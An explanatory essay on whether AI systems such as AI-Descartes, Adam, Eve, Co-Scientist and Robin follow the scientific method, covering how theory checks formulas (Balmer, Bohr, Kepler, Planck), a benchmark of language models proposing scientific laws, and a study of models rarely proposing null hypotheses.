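The proof therefore shows that the formula is at least as probable as *A*. That minimum may be lower than people expect, because *A* stands for all the axioms together. AI-Descartes used six for Kepler's third law, not counting the requirement that masses and distances be positive. If each axiom had a 95 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent. A scientist who was already 90 percent sure of the formula from the data would not have to become any surer because of the proof.

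Similar reasoning applies when the theory contradicts the formula. If *A* implies that *F* is false, P(*F*) can be at most 1 − P(*A*). Someone who is 99 percent sure of the accepted theory can assign a probability of at most 1 percent to a formula that contradicts it, however well the formula fits the data. To come to believe the formula, they would have to become less sure of the theory.

### What else a derivation can provide

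Scientists also hope to learn from a derivation whether a formula fits with the rest of what they know, why it holds, whether it needs correcting, and where it will stop working. A single derivation doesn't always show all of this.

Consistency with established theory is the easiest thing to show. Any formula that follows from a consistent theory is consistent with it, but so are many formulas that don't follow from it. For example, Newton's theory allows a planet to circle the Sun at any distance, so almost any rule about the spacing of the planets is consistent with it.

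It is harder to tell whether a deduction explains its conclusion, because logic alone doesn't settle this. A surveyor can deduce the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the Sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Likewise, Newton could deduce the inverse-square law from Kepler's third law and Kepler's third law from the inverse-square law, but most people would say that only the second deduction explains anything.

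Deriving a familiar formula from established theory can reveal corrections to it and limits on where it applies. The derivation may produce a slightly different formula, and the difference can be tested. It also depends on conditions, such as a low speed or a planet of small mass, and the formula may fail where they don't hold.

### Balmer's formula and Bohr's atom

Glowing hydrogen gives off light at only certain sharp wavelengths. Johann Balmer, a schoolteacher in Basel, looked for a formula that would produce them and published his result in 1885, as Balmer's *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen* describes. In units of 10⁻¹⁰ meters, the wavelength is

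λ = 3645.6 × *n*² / (*n*² − 4)

where *n* is a whole number from 3 upwards. Balmer chose the constant to fit four lines that the Swedish physicist Anders Ångström had measured. The table compares the formula with Ångström's values for those lines and with Hermann Vogel's for five ultraviolet ones, which *Balmer's formula* reproduces from Balmer's article.

| *n* | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
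| 3 | 6562.08 | 6562.10 |
| 4 | 4860.80 | 4860.74 |
| 5 | 4340.00 | 4340.10 |
| 6 | 4101.30 | 4101.20 |
| 7 | 3969.65 | 3969 |
| 8 | 3888.64 | 3887 |
| 9 | 3834.98 | 3834 |
| 10 | 3797.50 | 3795 |
| 11 | 3770.24 | 3769 |

Balmer pointed out that his formula's largest error on the first four lines was less than one part in 40,000. According to *magic numbers of quantum* (2011), he predicted the fifth line before a colleague told him that astronomers had already found it and several others. For all five ultraviolet lines, the formula gives a slightly longer wavelength than Vogel measured. But modern measurements of the last four are within about 0.4 of the formula, so it was more accurate than Vogel's measurements.

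For 28 years nobody could say why the formula worked. Then Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, took up Ernest Rutherford's picture of the atom, in which electrons surround a tiny, heavy nucleus. In a simplified version of his argument, the electron in a hydrogen atom has mass *m* and charge *e* and moves at speed *v* around a circle of radius *r*. The electrical attraction keeps it on the circle, so

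*e*²/*r*² = *mv*²/*r*

Only some orbits are possible, those for which

*mvr* = *nh*/2π

where *n* is a whole number and *h* is Planck's constant, which physicists had obtained from measurements of heat radiation. Combining the two equations gives the energy of each orbit:

*E* = −2π²*me*⁴ / (*n*²*h*²)

When the electron drops from orbit *n* to orbit 2, the atom gives off light whose frequency is the lost energy divided by *h*:

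ν = (2π²*me*⁴/*h*³) × (1/2² − 1/*n*²)

Balmer's formula has exactly this form when written for frequencies, with 3.29 × 10¹⁵ per second in front of the bracket. Bohr calculated this factor as 3.1 × 10¹⁵ from the values of *m*, *e* and *h* available in 1913. The 6 percent difference was within the uncertainty of those values.

Bohr knew Balmer's formula when he wrote his paper, so deriving the right shape is not strong evidence for his theory. The constant is much better evidence. Balmer had fitted it to hydrogen's spectrum, but Bohr calculated it from three quantities that other people had measured for other purposes. Bohr also pointed out that the same quantities determine a length about the size of an atom. With his values, the smallest orbit has a radius of about 0.55 × 10⁻¹⁰ meters.

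The derivation also showed how to extend the formula. Balmer had considered a more general version,

λ = 3645.6 × *n*² / (*n*² − *j*²)

where *j* is 2 for the lines he knew. Setting *j* to 1 gives 4861 for the first line, and all the other wavelengths in that series are also ones the original formula already gives. In Bohr's theory, the electron would fall to orbit 1 instead of orbit 2, and the first line would be at 1215, far into the ultraviolet. Theodore Lyman reported lines of this series in 1914. Balmer's extension and Bohr's agree perfectly for every line Balmer had, so nobody could have chosen between them from his data.

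Bohr also had to make a correction. Alfred Fowler, a British spectroscopist, objected that certain frequencies of electrically charged helium were 4.0016 times those of hydrogen, but Bohr's theory gave exactly 4. Bohr answered that he had treated the nucleus as fixed. The nucleus and the electron actually circle their common center of mass, and the lighter hydrogen nucleus moves more. Correcting for this motion raised the ratio to 4.0016.

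Bohr's derivation of Balmer's formula is about as favorable a case as one could hope for, but in 1913 his theory was far from established. Electromagnetic theory implied that a circling electron should radiate constantly and spiral into the nucleus, and Bohr assumed that it didn't. Balmer's formula was much more certain than these assumptions, so at first the derivation was mainly evidence for the theory. In the mid-1920s physicists replaced Bohr's orbits with quantum mechanics but kept Balmer's formula, which also follows from the newer theory.

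### Newton's correction of Kepler

According to Newton's theory, *D*³/*P*² varies slightly from planet to planet:

*D*³/*P*² = *G*(*M* + *m*) / 4π²

where *M* is the mass of the Sun and *m* that of the planet. The planet's mass matters because the Sun moves too, just as Bohr's nucleus does. Jupiter has about 1/1047 of the Sun's mass, so its ratio should be about 0.1 percent larger than that of a very light planet. Its period is about two days shorter than Kepler's version implies, out of nearly twelve years. Kepler had no hope of noticing this. But for two stars like the Sun, as far apart as the Earth and the Sun, the period is 258 days, not 365.

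Kepler's third law does not strictly follow from Newton's theory. The theory implies a different law, which Kepler's closely approximates when the planets are light compared with the sun. A program that kept only exactly derivable formulas would have discarded Kepler's law, a major discovery in astronomy. The AI-Descartes team avoided this by also measuring how far a formula is from the theory.

### The Titius–Bode rule

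In 1766, Johann Titius proposed his rule for the planets' distances from the Sun, and Johann Bode popularized it a few years later. The rule needs an exception for Mercury, whose predicted distance is just the 0.4 in the formula. The distances below are in units of the Earth's distance.

| Body | Rule | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 |
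| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres (found in 1801) | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.54 |
| Uranus (found in 1781) | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune (found in 1846) | 38.8 | 30.1 |

Astronomers found Uranus and Ceres after Titius had published his rule for the planets' distances from the Sun, and both were close to where the rule placed them. Someone who judged formulas only by their successful predictions would have had good reason to trust the rule, but it had no accepted derivation and it failed for Neptune.

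People shouldn't distrust every formula that lacks a derivation, since Balmer's had none until 1913. How much the lack matters depends on whether the theories of the time could have been expected to provide a derivation. In 1885 physicists had no theory of the atom from which a formula for hydrogen could have followed, so the lack of a derivation was little reason to doubt Balmer's. In 1800 astronomers had an excellent theory of orbits, and it gave no reason for each gap between planetary orbits to be about twice the last. A derivation would have needed an account of how the planets formed. The rule might have had such an explanation, but astronomers could see that one was missing.

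### Planck's formula

On 19 October 1900 the German physicist Max Planck presented a formula for the radiation inside a heated cavity. In modern notation, the energy at frequency ν and temperature *T* is

*u* = (8πν²/*c*³) × *h*ν / (exp(*h*ν/*kT*) − 1)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. The first factor counts the ways in which radiation of that frequency can vibrate inside the cavity, and the second is the average energy of each vibration. In classical physics the average is simply *kT*, whatever the frequency.

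Wilhelm Wien's earlier formula had agreed well with experiments at high frequencies, and in 1899 Planck believed he had derived it from electromagnetism and thermodynamics. Then Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum measured long infrared waves, for which Wien's formula gives far too little energy. Planck looked for a formula that worked at both high and low frequencies. The table compares the three formulas for different values of *x* = *h*ν/*kT*. Green light from a body as hot as the Sun's surface has an *x* of about 5.

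| *x* | Planck's formula, as a share of the classical value | Wien's formula, as a share of Planck's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 10% |
| 1 | 58% | 63% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 0.05% | over 99.9% |

Suppose someone had run AI-Descartes in 1900 with classical physics as its background theory. At *x* = 5, Planck's formula differs from the classical prediction by 97 percent. A formula on which a hot body gives off no radiation would differ by 100 percent, so the program would have rated Planck's formula as only slightly better than an obviously false one. Physicists took several years to see clearly that classical physics implied an average energy of *kT*, but a filter built on Planck's own 1899 argument would also have rejected his new formula and returned Wien's instead.

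A defender of theory checks can reply that a conflict with theory should start an investigation, not end one. This is a sensible way to use the check, but it doesn't settle whether the measurements or the theory is wrong, which is Duhem's problem. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy timed neutrinos from Switzerland arriving about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The physicists treated the conflict with relativity as a reason to check their equipment, and the main cause turned out to be a badly connected fiber-optic cable.

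Another reply is that we can compare the formula with rival sets of axioms, as the AI-Descartes team did for time dilation. AI-Hilbert can likewise choose among axioms that someone has listed. But in October 1900 nobody could have listed a rival set that implied Planck's formula, because none was known.

The remaining option is to revise the axioms, which AI-Noether attempts by removing one and searching for a replacement. Here the search would be almost too easy. Dividing Planck's formula by 8πν²/*c*³ leaves

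average energy = *h*ν / (exp(*h*ν/*kT*) − 1)

and replacing the classical *kT* with this makes the formula derivable at once. However, the new axiom is just the second half of the formula under another name. (AI-Noether could not have found even this one, because it handles only polynomials.)

Planck improved on this within two months, when he assumed in December that the energy of a vibrating body comes in units of *h*ν. In a simpler version that physicists worked out later, the possible energies are 0, *h*ν, 2*h*ν and so on, and the probability of each falls with its energy *E* as exp(−*E*/*kT*). The average energy is then the expression above. Einstein later used the same units to explain how light knocks electrons out of metals and why solids hold less heat at low temperatures, and Bohr used *h* in his model of the hydrogen atom. The obvious repair would have led to none of these results.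 A revised axiom is worth adopting when it has consequences that scientists can test independently of the formula it was meant to save.

### Deriving Kepler's laws from a theory that rests on them

Newton argued for universal gravitation partly from Kepler's laws, and astronomers then cited gravitation as a reason to believe those laws. If gravitation had no other support, citing it would add nothing to the case for them. The theory implies Kepler's third law, at least approximately, so the derivation shows that the approximate law is at least as probable as the theory. But the planetary data would already have made the law more probable than that.

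But gravitation had other support. Newton's comparison of the Moon with a falling stone used no planets. In 1758 Alexis Clairaut calculated from Newton's theory that Halley's comet would pass closest to the Sun in the middle of the following April. It did so in March, about a month early, after an absence of 76 years. The discovery of Neptune was a later success. Each success made gravitation more probable without relying on the relation between the known planets' periods and their distances. Because Kepler's law could be derived from gravitation, these successes also supported Kepler's law.

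The mass term is another sign that the reasoning isn't circular. Circular reasoning would have led Newton back to the law he started from, but he reached a different one that could be tested. Jupiter provides a fair test because astronomers can work out its mass from the motion of its moons and then check whether its own orbit around the Sun shows the small difference that Newton's version requires.

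Astronomers usually find the masses of binary stars by applying Newton's version of Kepler's law to their orbits. IBM Research describes the masses in its binary-star data as measurements. But if astronomers calculated them from the periods and distances, a program that finds the law in those data has only recovered the formula used to calculate the masses. The program's best candidate agreed with every period to within 0.53 percent, which is closer than one would expect if the masses came from independent estimates. Calculating the masses this way would make the data much weaker evidence for the law, but it wouldn't affect the team's demonstration that the theory picks out the right candidate.

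### Fit and scientific validity in AI systems

Theory can still be useful as a second check when nobody has a full set of axioms. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) introduced SciLaws-Bench, a benchmark that tests language models in this situation. Its 118 problems cover six disciplines and were drawn from 381 papers and about 8 million data points. In one part, the model receives real data and proposes a formula, and in the other it experiments on a simulated world whose hidden law is a new variation on a published formula.

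Each proposal for the real data gets two scores. The fit score measures how well it predicts held-back data. Matching the best published formula earns 50 percent, and perfect predictions earn 100 percent. The validity score is the share of requirements it meets on a list based on the scientific literature. For example, a quantity may have to stay positive, rise with temperature or approach a known limit. A formula that hides a lookup table or too many fitted numbers gets zero for validity. The table shows five of the 14 models, which ran with medium reasoning effort where that could be set.

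| Model | Fit | Validity | Recovery of the hidden law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3% | 82.9% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9% | 80.8% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 43.8% | 72.7% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1% | 80.9% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6% | 56.0% | 33.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol fitted the data much less well than Claude Opus 5.5, but its formulas were just as valid. Huang and colleagues compared every pair of models whose formulas for the same problem differed in fit. The better-fitting formula was also the more valid one in 53.6 percent of 9,279 comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no relationship. Even when the gap in fit was at least 40 points, the figure was only 66.4 percent.

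These figures probably understate the relationship, because a tie in validity counts as half an agreement and short lists of requirements produce many ties. But if 60 percent of the comparisons were ties, for instance, the scores would still agree in only 59 percent of the rest. A scientist who picked the best-fitting formula would often get one that didn't make physical sense.

In the nuclear problem with the false resonance, Qwen3.7-Max produced the formula with the best fit of all 14 models. The formula met only two of the five requirements and also failed the check for hidden numbers, so it scored zero for validity. The second check revealed a problem that the held-back data had not.

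In other cases, the requirements were too weak. One problem concerned how a proton's charge appears to electrons that hit it harder and harder. GPT-5.4-mini tried several formulas that fitted the available data about equally well, with a typical error of about 0.012. At the far end of the team's test range, they gave values from 0.09 to 1.02. Eight of the 14 models scored zero for fit on this problem, and seven of those eight had perfect validity scores. Those seven models' formulas met every requirement on the list but were badly wrong outside the data. The list could exclude only formulas that broke a requirement, whereas a proof from a correct theory would have excluded these as well.

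A weak check, one that requires less than a full derivation, also has an advantage, because it is less likely to reject a discovery when the accepted theory is wrong. Suppose a check on formulas for heat radiation had required only that the energy be positive, rise with temperature and fall toward zero at very high frequencies. In 1900 the classical formula would have failed, while Planck's and Wien's would both have passed, and experiments could then have decided between those two.

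Huang and colleagues also tested whether the models could reproduce the published formulas from memory, without data. They gave each model only the names, units and typical ranges of the quantities and asked five times for the standard formula. They counted a formula as reproduced if at least three answers matched it. All 14 models reproduced the formula in 11 problems, including Langmuir's equation, and none did in 46. On average, the models reproduced 32 percent of the formulas. In a separate comparison using ten models, the average was 28 percent for SciLaws-Bench and 59 percent for AI Feynman, an older collection of textbook formulas.

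Memory helped mainly with what scientists had already published. In the simulated worlds, the models recovered at least the published part of the law in 92 percent of runs when every model remembered it and in 61 percent when none did. They recovered the complete new law in only 12 to 13 percent of runs either way, though GPT-6 recovered it in 42 percent overall. A theory check can also succeed without any discovery, as when a model writes down Langmuir's equation from memory and a prover then validly derives it from Langmuir's axioms.

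### Proof in mathematics and proof in physics

In mathematics, only a proof settles a question, however much data supports the answer. A standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number has been too high for every sizeable number checked, but John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the primes are distributed, had passed more than ten trillion numerical checks but remained unproved until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved it. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), he released the proof in a computer-checkable form, reportedly about 17 million lines long.

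People still have to check that the computer verified the right statement. In late October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Yang–Mills theories, which Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills first wrote down in 1954, describe electromagnetism and both nuclear forces. Such a theory exists if it has an exact mathematical definition that satisfies the required axioms. A committee of five physicists examined the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, write that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

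In physics, even the right theorem does not show whether the theory describes nature. Mathematicians showed in the nineteenth century that curved geometries are as consistent as Euclid's, but this did not show which geometry describes the space around the Sun. The Yang–Mills proof is similarly limited. It covers the "pure" theory, which includes the particles that carry the force but no quarks, so it does not even describe the protons and neutrons on which physicists test their theory of the strong force.

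AI systems are now very good at the deductive part of physics. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes 50 unpublished research problems collected by the physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague. GPT-6 Astra's answers matched nearly 90 percent of the human ones. When the researchers examined the answers that differed, they found that most of the mistakes were in the human solutions and that the model had solved 49 of the 50 problems. But Kagan-Kans points out that experiment ties physics to the world. If machines make few mistakes in deduction, a wrong conclusion will usually come from a wrong premise, and finding out which premise is wrong may take new measurements.

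The existence proof matters to anyone who uses deduction as a check. Every statement follows from contradictory axioms, so a theorem prover that started from them could prove any formula. The existence proof rules out this problem for pure Yang–Mills theory. Physicists had relied on the theory for decades without such a proof. As 4gravitons (2026) explains in *Yang-Mills Exists*, they normally use approximations and simulations that have held up well in tests, and would have needed a rigorous proof only in a dispute with skeptics who rejected those methods.

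## Whether automated systems that reverse the order follow the scientific method

After Bohr derived Balmer's formula, physicists could look for new spectral lines that his theory predicted, but AI-Descartes stops after comparing its formulas with the theory. Whether such a program follows the scientific method depends on what people mean by it. Some mean a fixed sequence of steps, some mean a cycle that can start anywhere, and others mean a varied set of practices that have proved reliable.

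### What people mean by "the scientific method"

Bacon's method of moving gradually from observations to general claims is close to a fixed sequence of steps. The hypothetico-deductive method is another such sequence, and *The Automation of Science* (2009), by the team behind a robot named Adam, calls it the basis of science.

Bacon's method begins with observations and the hypothetico-deductive method begins with a hypothesis, so anyone who says that AI-Descartes has the order backwards has to say which order they mean. A hypothetico-deductivist can't object to where its formulas come from, because on that view a hypothesis can come from anywhere. The better objection is that the program doesn't deduce new observations from its formulas and check them.

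AI-Descartes more closely fits an older sequence, analysis followed by synthesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medieval thinkers paired analysis, from a phenomenon to the principles behind it, with synthesis, from those principles back to the phenomenon. The eighteenth-century mathematician Colin Maclaurin described Newton's method in similar terms. AI-Descartes also works in both directions, from data to a formula and from axioms towards that formula. But Maclaurin expected synthesis to explain new phenomena, whereas AI-Descartes applies it only to formulas it has already found.

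King thinks of science as a cycle. An AI Scientist, in his sense, must move from existing knowledge to questions, hypotheses and experiments, then use the results to revise that knowledge. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, call this "closed-loop learning", because the computer uses what it learns from one experiment in the next round. They complain that most discovery programs, including BACON, neither did this nor designed their own experiments.

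Pluralists doubt that any single sequence or cycle covers all of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls the lack of one method "a reason for its reliability as a practice", and recommends a moderate pluralism. More radical pluralists think that the success of any rule depends so heavily on its context that the rule explains little by itself. A pluralist would judge AI-Descartes by whether its results hold up. This seems the most sensible standard for a program, but it requires a track record, and the IBM Research team tested AI-Descartes on laws that people already knew.

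### Adam and Eve

A team led by Ross King built Adam to study baker's yeast. Biologists knew that certain chemical reactions take place in yeast, but not which genes produce the enzymes (proteins that speed up reactions) responsible for them. Sparkes and colleagues describe how Adam worked:

1. It searched a logical model of yeast metabolism for enzymes with no known gene.
2. It looked up genes that produce the same enzyme in other organisms.
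3. It searched the yeast genome for similar genes, and proposed that one of these produces the enzyme.
4. It deduced from the model which nutrients should affect the growth of yeast that lacks this gene.
5. It grew yeast with and without the gene, and with and without those nutrients, and compared the growth curves.

The third step is abduction and the fourth is deduction. Adam's robotic equipment could start about a thousand experiments a day, and people only had to bring supplies and take away waste.

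*The Automation of Science* reports that Adam tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes. Twelve hypotheses with no earlier evidence passed at the 5 percent level. If all 20 had been false, about one would have passed by chance. Biologists then confirmed three of Adam's conclusions by hand. They also found published evidence for six other hypotheses, which Adam had treated as open questions because its database was incomplete.

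Adam drew at least one unsafe conclusion despite going through the whole cycle, including a physical experiment. It inferred that a gene called YIL033C produces the enzyme glutaminase, because yeast without the gene responded differently to the relevant nutrients. But this gene also helps to regulate metabolism, which could explain the same result. Adam's background theory did not include this kind of regulation, so the program could not generate that explanation. Sparkes and colleagues add that the gene may do both jobs.

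Eve, Adam's successor, looks for drugs. In *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015) explain that Eve begins by testing a random selection from a library of compounds. After retesting the promising ones, it fits a formula that predicts a compound's activity from its chemical structure. It then chooses 64 untested compounds at a time for a combination of high predicted activity and high uncertainty, tests them, and refits the formula to the results.

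Eve therefore works in the data-first order and tests its hypotheses on new data in every round. The random start does not seem to make this unscientific. King nevertheless classes Eve as a self-driving laboratory, not an AI Scientist, because it mainly searches for good compounds rather than explanations.

Williams and colleagues emphasize their discovery that TNP-470, a compound that other researchers had investigated as a cancer drug, strongly inhibits an enzyme in the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax*. The parasite's enzyme was about 1,000 times as sensitive to the compound as the human version. When the team looked for existing drugs to reuse, it ran Eve only in the modes that screen compounds and retest the hits, so the discovery seems to have come from the part of Eve that forms no hypotheses.

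### Co-Scientist and Robin

Google's Co-Scientist takes its hypotheses from the published literature. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of language-model agents that propose hypotheses, criticize them, compare them in a tournament and rewrite the better ones. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues write that the system mirrors the reasoning behind the scientific method. But it has no laboratory, so people tested its hypotheses.

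In one test, Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. Cancer specialists chose five of its 30 highest-ranked suggestions, and three of the five inhibited leukemia cells in the laboratory. The team then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect.

The table shows how much KIRA6 it took to reach half of the maximum effect on each type of cell. A lower figure means the drug is more potent.

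| Cells | KIRA6 needed (nanomoles per liter) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukemia) | 144 |
| HL-60 (leukemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukemia) | 1,750 |
| TK6 (non-leukemia control) | 180 |

The result is promising only for KG-1a cells. Two of the other leukemia lines were less sensitive to the drug than the control cells, so a dose that harmed those lines would probably harm healthy cells too. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that the drug may work best against more primitive, stem-like leukemia cells, which is a new hypothesis that would need its own test.

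Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, also analyzes laboratory results. It proposes hypotheses and experiments, interprets the results and updates its hypotheses, according to the abstract of its *Nature* paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026). Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* summarizes its work on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. Robin suggested helping certain cells behind the retina engulf waste, and proposed drugs that might do this. One of them, ripasudil, worked in cell experiments. Robin then proposed a follow-up study of gene activity, and its analysis pointed to the gene ABCA1 as part of a possible mechanism.

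Both systems have so far tackled fairly simple hypotheses, which Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes as mostly of the form "this drug will work for that". Nature Asia reports that both teams want a scientist to stay involved throughout, and that Robin's suggested treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

The table compares these four systems with AI-Descartes.

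| System | Source of hypotheses | Use of deduction | New experiments | Revision of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Logical model of yeast and gene databases | Derives effects on growth | Adam designs and runs them | Updates the probabilities of its hypotheses |
| Eve | Results of a random screen | Little beyond calculating predictions | Eve chooses and runs them | Refits its formula after each batch |
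| AI-Descartes | Data from the user | Tests formulas against axioms | None | Ranks or rejects formulas but keeps the axioms |
| Co-Scientist | Published literature | Informal argument between agents | People choose and run them | Rewrites hypotheses after criticism |
| Robin | Published literature, then laboratory results | Informal reasoning | Robin proposes them and people run them | Proposes new hypotheses from the results |

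Researchers disagree about whether Robin completes the cycle. King lists the lack of a fully automated physical loop as Robin's main limitation, but Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha (2026), in *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection*, write that Robin "closes the loop with physical experiments". The disagreement is evidently over whether the loop counts as closed when people do the laboratory work.

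Who does the lab work seems a poor way to judge whether an automated system follows the scientific method, since many senior scientists leave that work to students and technicians. Who decides what to test matters more. In the leukemia study, experts chose the drugs from Co-Scientist's list, so they deserve some of the credit for the three successes out of five.

### The case for starting from data

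If the scientific method is a cycle, it has no fixed starting point. A scientist can begin with a theory, as Le Verrier did, or with a table of measurements, as Balmer did, and go through the same stages. The IBM Research team draws AI-Descartes as a "discovery cycle" and calls the drawing an interpretation of the scientific method. On this view, starting from theory is one way to carry out the method, and the team chose another.

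Scientists have long worked from data to theory, as Descartes did with light and physicists did with Balmer's formula. King wants future AI Scientists to move both from data to equations and from theory to predictions.

Viewing the scientific method as a cycle is a good answer to objections about order alone, because a cycle can start at any stage. A program must still include every stage to follow the method. Balmer, Bohr and Lyman completed the cycle for hydrogen together, though none of them did all of it.

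A program can likewise rely on other people's experiments. In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) built Theorizer, which reads papers about AI and proposes general laws. It produced 2,856 theories from 13,744 papers. The team then derived predictions from the laws and compared them with results in 4,554 papers from the following six months. The table shows how laws based on papers did when the team asked for accurate laws and when it asked for new ones.

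| Aim | Laws with any relevant new evidence | Share of that evidence in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51% | 90% |
| Novelty | 16% | 61% |

A language model judged whether each paper supported a prediction, so these figures are only approximate. Still, Theorizer's laws were tested against evidence that nobody had when the program formed them, and the program didn't have to run any experiments. But the experiments other people run may not test what matters. The later papers contained no relevant evidence on most of the new laws, even though the new laws most needed testing.

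### What AI-Descartes leaves out

Users supply all of AI-Descartes's data, and the program doesn't suggest which further measurements would be most useful.

The IBM Research team's system carries out only part of the discovery cycle. The team drew one diagram of the complete cycle and another of the system's components, with dotted lines in both marking techniques it had not yet built in. It also names experimental design and abductive reasoning as modules that would extend the system.

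People also give AI-Descartes its axioms, but this objection is weaker than it first appears because it applies to Adam as well. According to the University of Cambridge, biologists there helped build the model of yeast metabolism that Adam used and designed the basic format of its experiments. Human scientists also have to get most of their background theory from other people.

The two systems differ in what can happen when the theory is wrong. Adam's experiments could produce growth curves that conflicted with its hypotheses, and a biologist could trace the conflict to the model. AI-Descartes can detect that the original data disagree with the axioms, as it did with the Newtonian axioms for time dilation, but it can't make a new measurement to show whether the axioms, the data or an assumption about the instruments was at fault.

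The team claimed only that its work was a step towards automating the scientific method, which is fair because AI-Descartes automates the search for a formula and part of the formula's assessment. On the cyclical view, it performs some stages of the method but not all. On a pluralist view, a specialized technique doesn't have to cover every stage, any more than a telescope or a statistical test does.

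### King's standard and human theorists

King is stricter, writing that any break in the loop "returns the system to the status of a tool". By this standard AI-Descartes is a tool, and so are Co-Scientist and Robin, unless the people in their laboratories count as part of the system.

Taken literally, the requirement to run one's own experiments also excludes much of human science. Le Verrier calculated where Neptune should be, and Galle looked for it. Einstein used other people's figures for Mercury's orbit. If a program counts as a tool because it runs no experiments, it is hard to see why the same reasoning wouldn't apply to Einstein.

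King has a partial answer. His definition of an AI Scientist allows experiments to be physical or computational, so it covers people who work with simulations. Such people are common, and Sparkes and colleagues noted as early as 2010 that an increasing number of scientists no longer did physical experiments. But the definition doesn't cover Einstein, who explained Mercury's orbit by solving equations.

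Theorists belong to a community that does the experiments for them, but AI-Descartes also has users who could do experiments. If other people can complete the cycle of hypothesis and experiment for Einstein, they can also do so for a program.

Einstein had no laboratory either, but he chose his problem, replaced the accepted theory of gravity, and worked out what else astronomers should see if he was right, such as starlight bending near the Sun. AI-Descartes does none of these things, and this is the main difference between them. It is therefore better to call AI-Descartes a tool because it does not control its questions and axioms than because it lacks a laboratory. People also chose Adam's question, so by this reasoning Adam is closer to AI-Descartes than King's rule implies.

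Under King's more lenient rule, which asks only for *substantial parts* of the loop, Robin could be an AI Scientist and not a tool. His scale of autonomy is more useful than either rule. It has six levels:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Only the calculations or searches that people request |
| 1 | One limited scientific task |
| 2 | Several connected tasks, with frequent human selection or approval |
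| 3 | Whole cycles of experiment and revision, within a question people have set |
| 4 | A research program within a broad field that people have chosen |
| 5 | Open-ended research, including the choice of important problems |

King doesn't assign these five systems to levels, but going by his descriptions, Adam and Eve reach level 3, and Co-Scientist and Robin reach level 2. AI-Descartes falls between levels 1 and 2, since it connects two tasks but leaves the rest to its users. The scale measures how much people have to intervene, not the value of the results. King points out that a level 3 system might make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or mistaken work.

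### Whether AI systems reject bad ideas

A complete cycle is of little use if the system keeps its hypotheses regardless of the results. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined a related weakness in language models. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers that researchers post before publication). About 68 percent were in biology, 20 percent in medicine, 9 percent in social science and 3 percent in chemistry.

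For each preprint, a language model extracted the scientific puzzle, its context and the authors' own hypotheses. The team removed passages that revealed these hypotheses, then asked 26 models to propose hypotheses. Each participating author received five of the AI-generated hypotheses about their paper and rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 provided a total of 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

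The main finding about the models' hypotheses is that every model, including one that could search the web, proposed null hypotheses significantly less often than human authors did. A null hypothesis here is a prediction that an expected effect is absent. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8 percent of papers, and in 90.6 percent of those papers, none of the models proposed one.

Bao and colleagues suggest that models learn this from the scientific literature, since researchers often leave negative results unpublished. Gottweis and colleagues list Co-Scientist's lack of access to negative results as one of its limitations. A system that has no record of which ideas have failed may propose them again.

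However, someone can be reluctant to propose a null hypothesis and still be willing to accept a negative result. When Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the Earth's motion through the ether in 1887, they expected to detect it but reported that they had not. Their work was valuable because they accepted an answer they hadn't predicted, and counting null hypotheses doesn't measure that willingness.

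Bao and colleagues ran more relevant tests of language models as judges, in which three models rated the same hypotheses as the scientists. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, while the models put nearly everything in the upper middle of the nine-point scale. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores made little difference.

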